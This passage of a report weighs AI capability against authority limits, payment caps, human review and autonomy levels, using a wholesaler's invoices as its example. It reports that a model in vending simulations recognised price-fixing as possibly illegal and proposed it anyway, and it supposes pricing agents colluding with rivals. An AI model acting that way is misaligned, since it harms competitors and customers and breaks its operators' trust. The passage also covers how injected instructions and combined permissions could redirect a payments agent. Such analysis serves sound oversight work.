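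Least agency doesn't support choosing weaker models, although people sometimes cite it for that purpose. OWASP attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, all of which concern what a company connects to the model and lets it do. A read-only login protects a mailbox equally well whether the model is strong or weak, and OWASP lists "a poorly-performing model" among the things that can trigger damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to the confusion when it recommends limiting an agent's "capabilities" to the minimum for its current task, because its practical advice is about permissions, isolated computing environments and fresh authorisation for anything outside the task.

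### What a general system adds

Suppose a supplier merges with another firm, and its next invoice arrives under a new name with new bank details. A matching program refers it to the clerk. A general model can read the letter announcing the merger, look up the company register, find the old purchase order and conclude that the invoice is genuine. It can also follow an instruction such as "pay everything due before the holiday except what we're disputing with the boiler people", which a matching program can't process.

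Belcak and colleagues address the opposing argument that large models do better than small ones of the same generation across many language tasks, including specialised ones. One proposed explanation is that large models have an internal "semantic hub" that combines meaning across languages and kinds of data, and that small models lack room for one. They reply that a company can train a small model for its task or let it reason for longer, and that well-designed agents split complex problems into pieces too simple for broad understanding to matter.

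The last reply matters most, but it assumes that a person or a larger model has already worked out the pieces, which nobody has done for an exception. The paper accepts general models where a task needs open-ended reasoning or conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also defaults to small models and reserves large ones for the hardest cases and for safety-critical judgement. Both therefore recommend a mixture, so the wholesaler would still have to decide which invoices go to which model.

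A general system may also detect that a request is wrong. This is the most attractive argument for generality, but it has the weakest support. In the vending simulations, Claude Opus 5 identified price-fixing as possibly illegal and proposed it anyway, so a system that detects a problem won't necessarily report it. A general system also reads more kinds of documents, which gives a fraudster more to forge. If an invoice came with a fake merger letter, the matching program would refer the invoice to the clerk, whereas the general model might accept the letter as real.

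### Tools, agents and services

AI safety writers debated a more ambitious version of this choice long before companies could buy agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays them, so he can ignore the result or ask for another.

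In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The tool then explains its answer to a person, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps, so even an extremely intelligent system could remain a tool, which would be much safer than an agent. His proposal limits a system's authority without limiting its capability. The wholesaler's read-only frontier model, which recommends payments that a clerk then makes, is a tool in this sense.

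The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the arrangement would not last. His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process determines the total time once engineers have sped up every other step. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the decision. A firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets better.

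Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think. He adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act, since an agent that only communicates is a tool. The need for enough data matters a great deal in business. The proof compares the best that each kind of system can do, but a company worried about losing money cares more about how badly a system could perform.

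*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Developers would supply general ability through a large collection of services, each built and tested for a bounded task, including the development of new services. Nobody would need a single general agent with goals of its own. A service with a bounded task could still use broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology but only turns one text into another. On this view, the wholesaler could have an invoice service with very broad knowledge and a very narrow task.

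Drexler also disputed how far competition would push people out of decision-making. In missile guidance or financial trading, the need for speed favours direct control by AI. Strategic decisions are slower and carry higher stakes, and a system good enough to make them is good enough to offer people excellent options. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

Gwern better predicted what companies would buy, since many now use agents where they could have used tools. But while the pressure in his trading example is speed, the wholesaler's is mainly the clerk's wages, because a supplier who allows 30 days for payment doesn't care whether approval takes a second or an afternoon. For depot closures, where the clerk's wages are trivial compared with the stakes, Drexler's argument seems right. The products on sale also combine the two predictions, since a vendor typically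 takes one very general model and gives it instructions and tools for a particular job. That produces Drexler's bounded service only if the tools limit what the model can do. If only the instructions limit it, someone who injects a new instruction can still use the model's other abilities.

### Two narrow systems that lost a fortune

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its order-routing software, which did one job and had almost no general capability. The firm had installed a new version on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the update activated old code that kept sending orders to the market without recording that it had already filled them.

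The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, reported in 2013 that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Gwern finds the episode unsurprising, because no high-frequency trader can keep many people in the process and stay profitable, and those who remain may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

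Zillow, an American property website, lost money over a period of months on homes it bought to resell quickly. It used a model that estimates house prices to help set its offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced a write-down of about $304 million on its stock of houses and said it would close its home-buying business. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Managers' decisions about how many homes to buy and how fast to expand also contributed to the losses.

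A more general system might have questioned Knight's flood of orders, although the people who received the 97 emails had general intelligence and did not act on them. It probably would not have prevented Zillow's losses, because understanding contracts and emails doesn't make it possible to predict house prices months ahead. A working limit on exposure would have helped in both cases, however capable the software was.

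### What a narrow system costs the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler has grown and now receives 10,000 invoices a month. All the figures here are invented. The narrow system refers 1,000 invoices to staff, at $8 of staff time each, and makes 45 errors, which cost an average of $200 each. Its running cost is small enough to ignore. The general system refers no invoices to staff, makes 40 errors and costs $3,000 a month to run.

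| Monthly cost | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $8,000 | $0 |
| Errors | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Running cost | Ignored | $3,000 |
| Total | $17,000 | $11,000 |

The general system saves $6,000 a month, $1,000 from greater accuracy and $5,000 from doing without the staff. A better matching program that referred 250 invoices instead of 1,000 would cost $11,000 and eliminate that saving.

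Now suppose that the general system could also do something outside its role, such as sending a batch of payments to a fraudster, at a cost of $500,000. If *p* is the probability of this in any month and *L* the loss, the general system is cheaper on average as long as

11,000 + *pL* < 17,000, or *p* < 6,000 / *L*.

With a loss of $500,000, the break-even probability is 1.2% a month, or about once in seven years. A payment cap that limits the loss to $50,000 raises that probability to 12% a month, or about once in eight months.

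| Probability of the out-of-role action, per month | Narrow system | General system, no cap | General system, $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $17,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 1.2% | $17,000 | $17,000 | $11,600 |
| 3% | $17,000 | $26,000 | $12,500 |
| 12% | $17,000 | $71,000 | $17,000 |

Choosing the narrow system costs the wholesaler $6,000 a month but avoids the risk entirely. The cap removes nine-tenths of the loss and keeps most of the saving, but it will sometimes stop legitimate payments. Sending 200 of them to staff each month would cost $1,600 and lower the break-even probability to 8.8%, still more than seven times the figure without a cap.

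The cap also makes the decision easier to base on evidence, since nobody knows *p*. If the months are independent, the wholesaler would need almost 21 years without an incident to be 95% confident that *p* is below 1.2%, but only two years to be equally confident that it is below 12%. The wholesaler will probably replace the model well before either period ends, but testing can more plausibly settle whether *p* is below 12% than whether it is below 1.2%.

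Comparing averages makes the system without a cap look better than it is, because a firm that could not survive losing $500,000 should refuse the risk even when *p* is well below 1.2%. The calculation also favors the narrow system by assuming that it never fails badly. With invoices averaging £800, or roughly $1,000, a fault that paid every invoice twice would send out an extra $10 million in a month. Most suppliers would return the money, but Knight's experience suggests capping the matching program as well.

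A company can also combine the two, using the narrow system for routine invoices and the general model for only the 1,000 exceptions, which would cost $300 at 30 cents each. If the model made ten more errors on them than the staff would have, the total cost would be $11,300, almost the same as using the general model for everything. The model would read a tenth as many documents from outsiders, but a fraudster's invoice is more likely than most to be among the exceptions.

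### Making a limit on authority hold

The wholesaler's $50,000 cap has to apply to the combined value of unusual payments, such as those to a new bank account or without a purchase order. It can't apply to all payments, because ordinary invoices come to about $10 million a month. A limit of $2,000 on each payment would still let through 250 false payments, adding up to the whole $500,000.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several points at which a company can set such limits. It can restrict which tools the agent sees, check whether the current step needs the chosen tool, restrict the recipient and amount in a single request, limit how much data the model gets back, and limit what a subordinate agent inherits. The payment cap is the third kind. The paper adds that a mechanism must also be judged by how often it blocks legitimate work and how much it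 burdens users, and that the field has no agreed way to measure this.

Limits outside the model, unlike limits on capability, may still work when the model becomes more capable. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system that determines permissions anew for each task, and argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however sophisticated its reasoning. If so, the wholesaler could upgrade its model without redesigning the cap.

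That holds for each credential on its own. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions which look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination, and that an agent without access to something may still be able to approve access for someone else. Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent update suppliers' contact records, which include their bank details, and also pay existing suppliers without a gate. A fraudster who gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details can then rely on it to send payments to the new account, and these won't count as payments to a new supplier. A more capable agent is likely to find more of these combinations, so its owner has to examine the permissions together.

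Asking the agent to restrain itself is less dependable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often choose a tool with more privilege than the task needs, and that companies grant too much privilege because broad permissions help an agent finish its work. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests whether labelling the tools helps. It uses ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which ordinary tools fail at the first attempt with a temporary error, while three tools that are more powerful, each sufficient for the task, remain available. A careful agent would try the ordinary tool again. The paper finds that labels help, especially when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but treats them as a supplement to outside enforcement rather than a replacement.

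A cap on payments doesn't prevent other kinds of losses, since the agent could still send a customer list to a stranger. Pricing is even harder to control with a cap, because a system that changes each price by no more than 5% a week can stay within its authority every week while gradually forming a cartel with rivals. For pricing, the wholesaler would need other limits, such as denying the system any channel to competitors. A narrow pricing rule might be worth its disadvantages if it were really unable to collude.

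## Does a more capable AI weaken human oversight?

Under the wholesaler's $50,000 cap, unusual payments above the limit go to a clerk, so the cap protects the company only if she checks them. If the system is right 99 times in 100, she has little reason to read each payment closely. Several economic models describe this problem, and some imply that a company should use a worse AI than it could buy. Experiments support that advice much less strongly than the models do.

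### A model in which a better AI earns less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority to a firm with one employee and one AI. The firm is choosing a project, but at first nobody knows what each one would pay. The best project for the firm pays it B. The employee's favourite pays the firm αB, where α measures how well her preferences serve the firm. If α is 0.8, the firm earns 80% as much from her favourite as from the best project. Other projects lose so much money that the firm would rather do nothing, and earn zero, than choose without knowing the payoffs.

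At the wholesaler, the projects might be possible suppliers of copper pipe. The buyer's favourite is reliable and pleasant to deal with but charges more than the best alternative.

The AI identifies the best project with probability E. The employee chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability that she learns what the projects pay. She chooses e before she knows whether the AI has found anything.

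Suppose the AI has the final say. With probability E it finds the best project and the firm gets B. Otherwise the firm relies on the employee, who has found her favourite with probability e. The firm's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The employee's effort makes a difference only when the AI fails. In the simplest example, her favourite project is worth 1 to her and effort costs her e²/2. A little more effort then costs e per unit and brings her 1 − E per unit, so she stops at e = 1 − E. Substituting this into the firm's payoff gives

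EB + (1 − E)²αB.

The square appears because a better AI reduces the employee's contribution in two ways. Fewer decisions depend on her, and she is less likely to have an answer for those that do. The table shows the result for α = 0.8.

| AI's success rate, E | Employee's effort | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.80B |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.69B |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.73B |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80B |
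| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91B |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00B |

The payoff is lowest at E = 1 − 1/(2α), which is 0.375 here, and returns to its starting level at E = 2 − 1/α, or 0.75. A firm offered an AI that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore do better without it.

The firm could instead give the employee the final say. She then follows the AI only when she has found nothing herself, and her effort is 1 − βE, where β is the value she gets from the firm's best project divided by the value she gets from her favourite. If β is 0.5, she dislikes the AI's choices enough to keep working. At E = 0.375, her effort is 0.81 and the firm gets 0.72B, which is more than with the AI in charge but less than with no AI.

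Athey and colleagues use the model to distinguish four types of AI. A *replacement AI* has the final say, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible because it will eventually do the whole job. An *augmentation AI* advises an employee who has the final say, and the firm also wants it to improve because her effort barely responds to its quality. An *unreliable AI* has the final say, but the firm keeps its success rate below what is technically possible so that the employee keeps working. An *antagonistic AI* advises an employee who has the final say, and the firm biases it towards projects she dislikes, which makes her work harder to avoid having to accept its recommendation.

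When comparing the two arrangements, they mistakenly give the advantage of AI authority in the quadratic example as (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B, which is the rate at which the advantage changes as E rises. The advantage itself is (1 − α)E(1 − E)B, which is positive for every imperfect AI. The example therefore doesn't support their remark that a weaker AI makes human authority more attractive. But the correct formula assumes β = 1, and human authority can be the better arrangement when β is lower, as it was above.

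*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) repeats the case for a weaker AI, noting that an organisation may invest less in AI reliability when the information its people gather is valuable enough.

### The assumptions behind the dip

The example assumes an excellent employee who, without an AI, chooses e = 1 and always finds her favourite project. The general version of the model rules this out by making the last bit of effort infinitely costly. Suppose effort costs *k* times as much. She then chooses e = (1 − E)/k, and the firm gets EB + (1 − E)²(α/k)B. As the AI improves, this payoff falls at first only if α/k is greater than one half, that is, if the employee working alone would earn the firm more than half of the best possible payoff. With α = 0.8 and k = 2, she would earn the firm 0.40B alone, so every improvement in the AI raises the firm's payoff. In this version of the model, a company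 has no reason to hold back an AI in a job that people do badly.

The timing of the employee's effort matters even more. If she could wait until the AI reported finding nothing, she would know her effort mattered and choose e = 1. The firm would get EB + (1 − E)αB, which at E = 0.375 is 0.875B instead of 0.69B. The wholesaler's matching program works this way, because a clerk who gets an invoice from the program knows that nobody else has dealt with it. An AI that can detect its own failures removes the problem without being less capable.

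An AI that pays a false invoice doesn't flag its mistake, so the clerk would have to check before knowing whether a check was needed. The model fits her incentives in that case, but it understates the loss because its AI either finds the best project or finds none, and the firm loses nothing when it finds none.

Finally, Athey and colleagues let the firm change who decides and how good the AI is, but not what the employee earns for being right. A company would normally consider paying her to be attentive before it considered making its AI worse.

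### What attention costs

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose that properly checking one invoice takes the clerk $1 worth of effort and catches any error, that each undetected error costs the wholesaler $200, and that nobody can see whether she checked. The wholesaler offers her a bonus for every invoice that turns out to have been paid correctly. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, checking raises her chance of the bonus by only *p*, because she gets the bonus without checking whenever the AI is right. She will check only if the bonus is at least $1/*p*, while her check is worth $200 × *p* to the wholesaler.

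| AI's error rate | Value of a check to the wholesaler | Bonus per correct invoice needed to get one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $10 |
| 5% | $10 | $20 |
| 1% | $2 | $100 |
| 0.5% | $1 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $0.20 | $1,000 |

At a 10% error rate, the bonus is worth paying. Below 0.5%, checking takes more effort than it is worth, so the wholesaler should stop asking for it even if it could monitor the clerk constantly. The paradox arises between about 7% and 0.5%, where checking would be worthwhile but this kind of bonus costs more than the errors it prevents. If an undetected error cost $500,000 instead of $200, that range would be about 0.14% to 0.0002%. The problem is therefore greatest for rare, expensive failures, which are the ones companies most want a person to catch.

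According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary written with the help of generative AI, a rational manager in this position may delay adopting the better system, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable, so that people can concentrate on the weak areas. This is close to the fix for the problem in Athey and colleagues' model, where the employee works hardest when she knows the AI has failed.

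Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to other pay schemes. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. They also prove that no scheme based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with a colleague, avoids the problem completely. For these more general schemes, the minimum payment to a risk-neutral worker grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The logarithmic growth is a lower limit, so the payment under a particular scheme may rise faster.

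Both results depend on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. If the wholesaler could fine the clerk $1,000 for each missed error, then at an error rate of 0.1% every unchecked invoice would cost her $1 on average. She would check, and the company would rarely collect a fine. Few clerks would accept such a contract and many countries restrict deductions from wages, but the risk of dismissal or of losing a professional licence has a similar effect. The proof for general schemes also requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. A company that revised its bonuses for each new model, and judged thousands of decisions together, might be able to pay less.

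The other solution is to stop tying the reviewer's reward to errors the AI makes on its own. Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant known errors among the cases and pay the reviewer for each one she catches, so that her incentive depends on how often the company plants them.

### When people misjudge the AI

The workers in these models know exactly how good their AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when they don't. A worker spends a fixed time *t₀* setting up each project, lets the AI attempt it, and then spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability

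1 − exp(−αs − t).

Here *s* is the AI's scale, a measure of its size and computing power, and α is the rate at which scale turns into success on this task. (In Athey and colleagues' model, α described the employee's preferences instead.) The product αs is the AI's strength at the task. An AI of strength 0.3 succeeds without help 26% of the time.

More review raises the chance of success but leaves less time for other projects. To complete the most successful projects in the time available, the worker should choose *t* so that

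t + t₀ + 1 = exp(αs + t),

and should stop reviewing altogether once αs reaches ln(1 + t₀). If set-up takes one hour, that point is 0.693, where the AI alone succeeds half the time. Suppose the AI's true strength is 0.3 but workers believe that it is 0.7.

| Situation | Review time per project | Projects that succeed | Successes per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 68% | 0.318 |
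| AI of strength 0.3, correctly judged | 0.69 hours | 63% | 0.372 |
| AI of strength 0.3, believed to be 0.7 | None | 26% | 0.259 |

When workers judge the AI correctly, it raises output by 17%, because they finish enough extra projects to make up for a lower success rate. The workers who overrate it finish a project every hour, but so many fail that they would have done better without the AI. This is the scaling paradox, in which a larger model lowers output over some range if workers overrate the AI badly enough. With these numbers, if workers stop reviewing as soon as they think that is right, and they overrate the AI's strength by a factor of more than about 1.8, they produce less than they would without it.

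The mistake does less harm as the AI improves. Once the AI's true strength exceeds about 0.38, workers who never check still do better than workers without an AI, and at 0.7 they are right not to check.

Applying that conclusion to payments would be reckless, because Qi and Wang assume a failed project earns nothing but loses nothing. That assumption fits a failed draft of a sales letter, but not a payment to a fraudster. If each failure cost nine times what a success earned, the worker in this example should keep reviewing until the AI succeeded 95% of the time on its own, instead of 50%.

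Underrating the AI is safer than overrating it. A sceptical worker spends too long on each project, so her output grows more slowly as the AI improves, but it never falls. Mild scepticism can even raise the firm's profit, because the firm, not the worker, pays for the AI on every project and so wants her to take more care and do fewer projects than she would choose. Qi and Wang therefore suggest giving workers accurate information about failure rates on their own tasks, especially when they trust the AI too much, or in some cases charging them part of the cost of using it. They also cite press reports of employers who judge staff partly by how much they use AI tools, which rewards workers for overrating the AI.

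Qi and Wang give several reasons to doubt that experience will correct these beliefs, including the speed at which new models arrive and a problem that other researchers call verification bias. A manager who rejects the AI's advice often never learns whether it was right. If the wholesaler's sales manager overrules a proposed price cut, no sales figures will show how the cut would have worked.

Workers can also stop checking an AI's work without misjudging anything. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a theoretical paper, models workers who each decide whether to do a task themselves or give it to the AI, and how carefully to verify the result. Each worker cares about her own effort, while her employer also bears losses that she doesn't. In the model, getting an AI makes workers who are good at spotting errors more valuable to the employer, but makes some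 who are bad at it less valuable, because they rationally hand over the work and check little. A small difference in ability can move a worker from doing the task herself to handing it over entirely. A department's average performance could therefore hide a few reviewers who approve everything.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A clerk who rarely sees an error may also forget how to find one. *The Institutional Window* (2026) discusses a "reliability paradox", which it takes from work by Singh and colleagues. People learn from handling the AI's failures at rate φ and lose skill at rate γ when the machine does the work. If the AI fails in a share π of cases, the share that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant is

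h = γ/(φπ + γ).

Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget. They must then work half of the cases themselves if the failure rate is 10%, and 91% of them if it is 1%. Having people work 91% of the cases would remove most of the reason for having the AI.

These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. *The Institutional Window* shows that the required share still rises with reliability if they learn something, but less than they would from a failure. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, however, the share rises only from 15% at a 10% failure rate to 17% at a 1% failure rate. That increase would hardly affect how the wholesaler divided up the invoices, so whether the paradox matters in practice depends on how much clerks learn from invoices that turn out to be fine.

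### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether better AI makes people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to judge only the mathematical ability of the candidates in 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew how each candidate had scored. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

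Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told them how accurate their system was. They assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right, and then assessed the 32 that counted. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with his estimates of each system's effect.

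| Assistance | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | n/a | 20 seconds |
| AI about 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| AI about 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| AI more than 99% accurate | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect systems did slightly better, as Dell'Acqua had predicted, but the gap was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). He also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it to make a ten-point accuracy score. Recruiters with the weaker system scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. He had registered both measures in advance, but the evidence that a worse AI produced better decisions is weak.

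The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker system spent ten seconds longer. Clicks, the other measure of effort, did not differ reliably between the two groups. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a mediocre AI increases people's effort than that a good one reduces it.

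Jason Collins, an economist, drew a different lesson from the same figures. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the 85% system alone would have been right far more often than the recruiters who used either it or the weaker system. He concludes that a company should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks of this kind. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong were only as accurate as the 85% system alone, because they rejected about one recommendation in seven.

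A rough calculation supports him. Recruiters using the 85% system overruled it on about 26% of applications and were about 11 percentage points less accurate than it was, so they must have overruled it correctly on about 8% of applications and wrongly on about 18%. They intervened too much, or in the wrong places, rather than too little.

The result also differs from Dell'Acqua's own theoretical model, which assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer. His recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help, less often than either imperfect AI, so making them work harder could not have had the effect it has in the model.

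Collins doubts that the main result would replicate. Besides giving different accuracy figures for the two systems, the instructions described one as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". If the wording caused the result, a company could get the same extra attention by describing a good AI more modestly, without making it worse. The study has also remained a working paper for years, and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which Dell'Acqua co-wrote in 2026, still cites it as one.

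Collins's argument is limited too, because the recruiters had to predict a test score from a short application and so had little information that an algorithm could not use. A real recruiter may interview the candidate or call a former employer. Dell'Acqua was concerned with jobs where people know things that the machine doesn't, and we can learn little about those jobs from his experiment.

### Evidence from other tasks

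*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people. It also did worse on decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, looked more promising. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern. The experiments predate current models, and a stronger AI will more often outperform people, so companies have less reason to expect a human reviewer to improve its routine decisions.

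Average performance on ordinary cases may not show how well people cope when automation fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, found that as the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood less of what was going on and coped worse with failures. These harms were greatest when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

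Onnasch and colleagues compared machines by how much of the job they did, not how well they did it, so in this report's terms their results concern autonomy and decision authority more than capability. The results suggest that the wholesaler's clerk will catch more failures if the system shows the purchase order, the delivery note and the differences between them than if it shows "Recommended: pay". The company can make that change with any model.

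*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It includes missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, and following a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. Qi and Wang cite a review covering aviation, medicine and process control that found the bias even among trained experts and concluded that standard countermeasures don't eliminate it. They also cite experiments in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to make wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right. But people can be inattentive even without a capable AI, as the unheeded emails at Knight Capital show.

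People can also trust AI too little. Qi and Wang describe an experiment in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance when the stakes were low, but only 51% did when the stakes were high. A firm that tells its staff to be more suspicious of AI may therefore make them less likely to accept bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

Qi and Wang discuss several more recent experiments that come closer to the work of supervising an AI agent. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers expected AI tools to speed them up by more than 20% and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved time, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current ones, but the result shows that people can misjudge an AI's effect on their own work just after using it.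 In another 2025 experiment, larger models raised productivity less in agentic work with many steps than in single analytical tasks. In a 2026 study, unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

In most of these studies, a person judges one answer at a time or works alongside a tool. A clerk supervising a payments agent sees hundreds of completed actions over months, nearly all of them correct. The clerk probably has more incentive to stop paying attention than a participant in a one-hour experiment with a bonus. This is a reason to take the theories seriously despite the weak laboratory support, and for a company to measure which errors its own reviewers catch.

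### A weaker AI, a better-paid reviewer or no reviewer

The recruiters show that a reviewer can do harm as well as good, which the bonus calculation left out. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *q* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrules, *M* the cost of each of those mistakes, and *c* the cost of her time. Reviewing every decision is worthwhile only if

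pqL > (1 − p)fM + c.

For routine invoices, the wholesaler should usually remove the reviewer. In the earlier calculation, the general system made 40 errors, each costing $200, in 10,000 invoices. Even a clerk who caught every error and never raised a false alarm would save only 80 cents an invoice, less than the $1 a proper check costs. The company could still sample a small share of invoices to check whether the error rate had changed.

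Changes to suppliers' bank details are different. Suppose one in 500 of the changes that the system accepts is fraudulent, each fraud would cost $50,000, and a clerk catches half of them. Each check is then worth $50 on average. If it takes $8 of her time and a false alarm leads only to another phone call, the wholesaler should pay for it. A bonus for accuracy would work poorly because fraud is so rare. But the contracting paradox applies to effort that the employer can't see, and the wholesaler can make this effort visible by requiring the clerk to call the supplier on a number already on file and record whom she spoke to. It can then pay her an ordinary wage.

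Holding back the AI makes sense in a narrower set of cases, where the person does the job well without help, knows things the AI can't learn, and would stop gathering that knowledge if the AI got better. The AI's failures would also have to go unnoticed. At the wholesaler, pricing comes closest to meeting these conditions. The sales manager knows from conversations which builders are about to win large contracts and which are angry about a late delivery. If a good pricing system led her to stop making those calls, the company might not see the loss in its sales figures for months.

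Using a less capable model is still a crude way to keep her talking to customers by telephone, because it would also price the other 12,000 products badly. The company could instead ask her to write down her own price for the important accounts before she sees the system's, which would give her a reason to know the customer and create a record of who was right. It could also exclude those accounts from the system. Both measures limit what the AI decides without reducing its capability, and the company can reverse them if the records show that the system's prices were better than hers.

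The calculation also leaves out reasons for keeping a human reviewer that are unrelated to accuracy. A rejected job applicant may want an explanation from someone who can change the decision, and the law requires human oversight of some decisions regardless of error rates. A company that keeps a reviewer for these reasons should not also count her as protection against errors unless it has measured how many she catches.

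## How much should the system be allowed to do without approval?

Once a company has decided which decisions deserve a human reviewer, it still has to decide when the system must wait for one. The wholesaler could make its system wait before every payment, only before unusual ones, or never. Researchers have proposed a scale for describing these arrangements and several formulas for choosing among them. The formulas depend on quantities that few businesses could measure today, so cruder tools such as spending limits and payment delays are still important.

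### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues assign an agent a level based on the role it leaves to its user. In their example, an agent that researches and writes a report uses the same model and tools at every level. The wholesaler's system could also change level without changing its model or tools.

| Level | User's role | The wholesaler's system | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
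| 1 | Operator | Finds purchase orders and summarises disputes when the clerk asks | Directs the work and approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the invoices with the clerk | Edits its work or takes over any invoice |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the month's payments, and asks her about disputed charges and priorities | Pauses it and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Pays without consulting her, except for the kinds of payment she listed in advance | Approves or rejects those payments and supplies passwords |
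| 5 | Observer | Pays everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the logs or switches it off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in what the system asks. When a boiler manufacturer raises its prices, a level 3 system asks the sales manager how much of the increase her customers would accept, then uses her answer to form its proposal. A level 4 system proposes a 4% price increase and asks her to approve or reject it. She makes the final decision in both cases.

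Feng and colleagues consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are agents in sealed environments and tasks where human intervention makes the result worse, as happened when Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled a good system. On that reasoning, the wholesaler might use level 4 for routine invoices, level 3 for prices and level 1 for any decision about closing a depot.

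The scale doesn't account for the size of an agent's actions, so an agent that can pay $500 and one that can pay $50,000 can both be level 4. It also doesn't guarantee that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. In the second phase of Project Vend, for example, the shop agent's approver was an AI manager that ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

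### Certificates for autonomy

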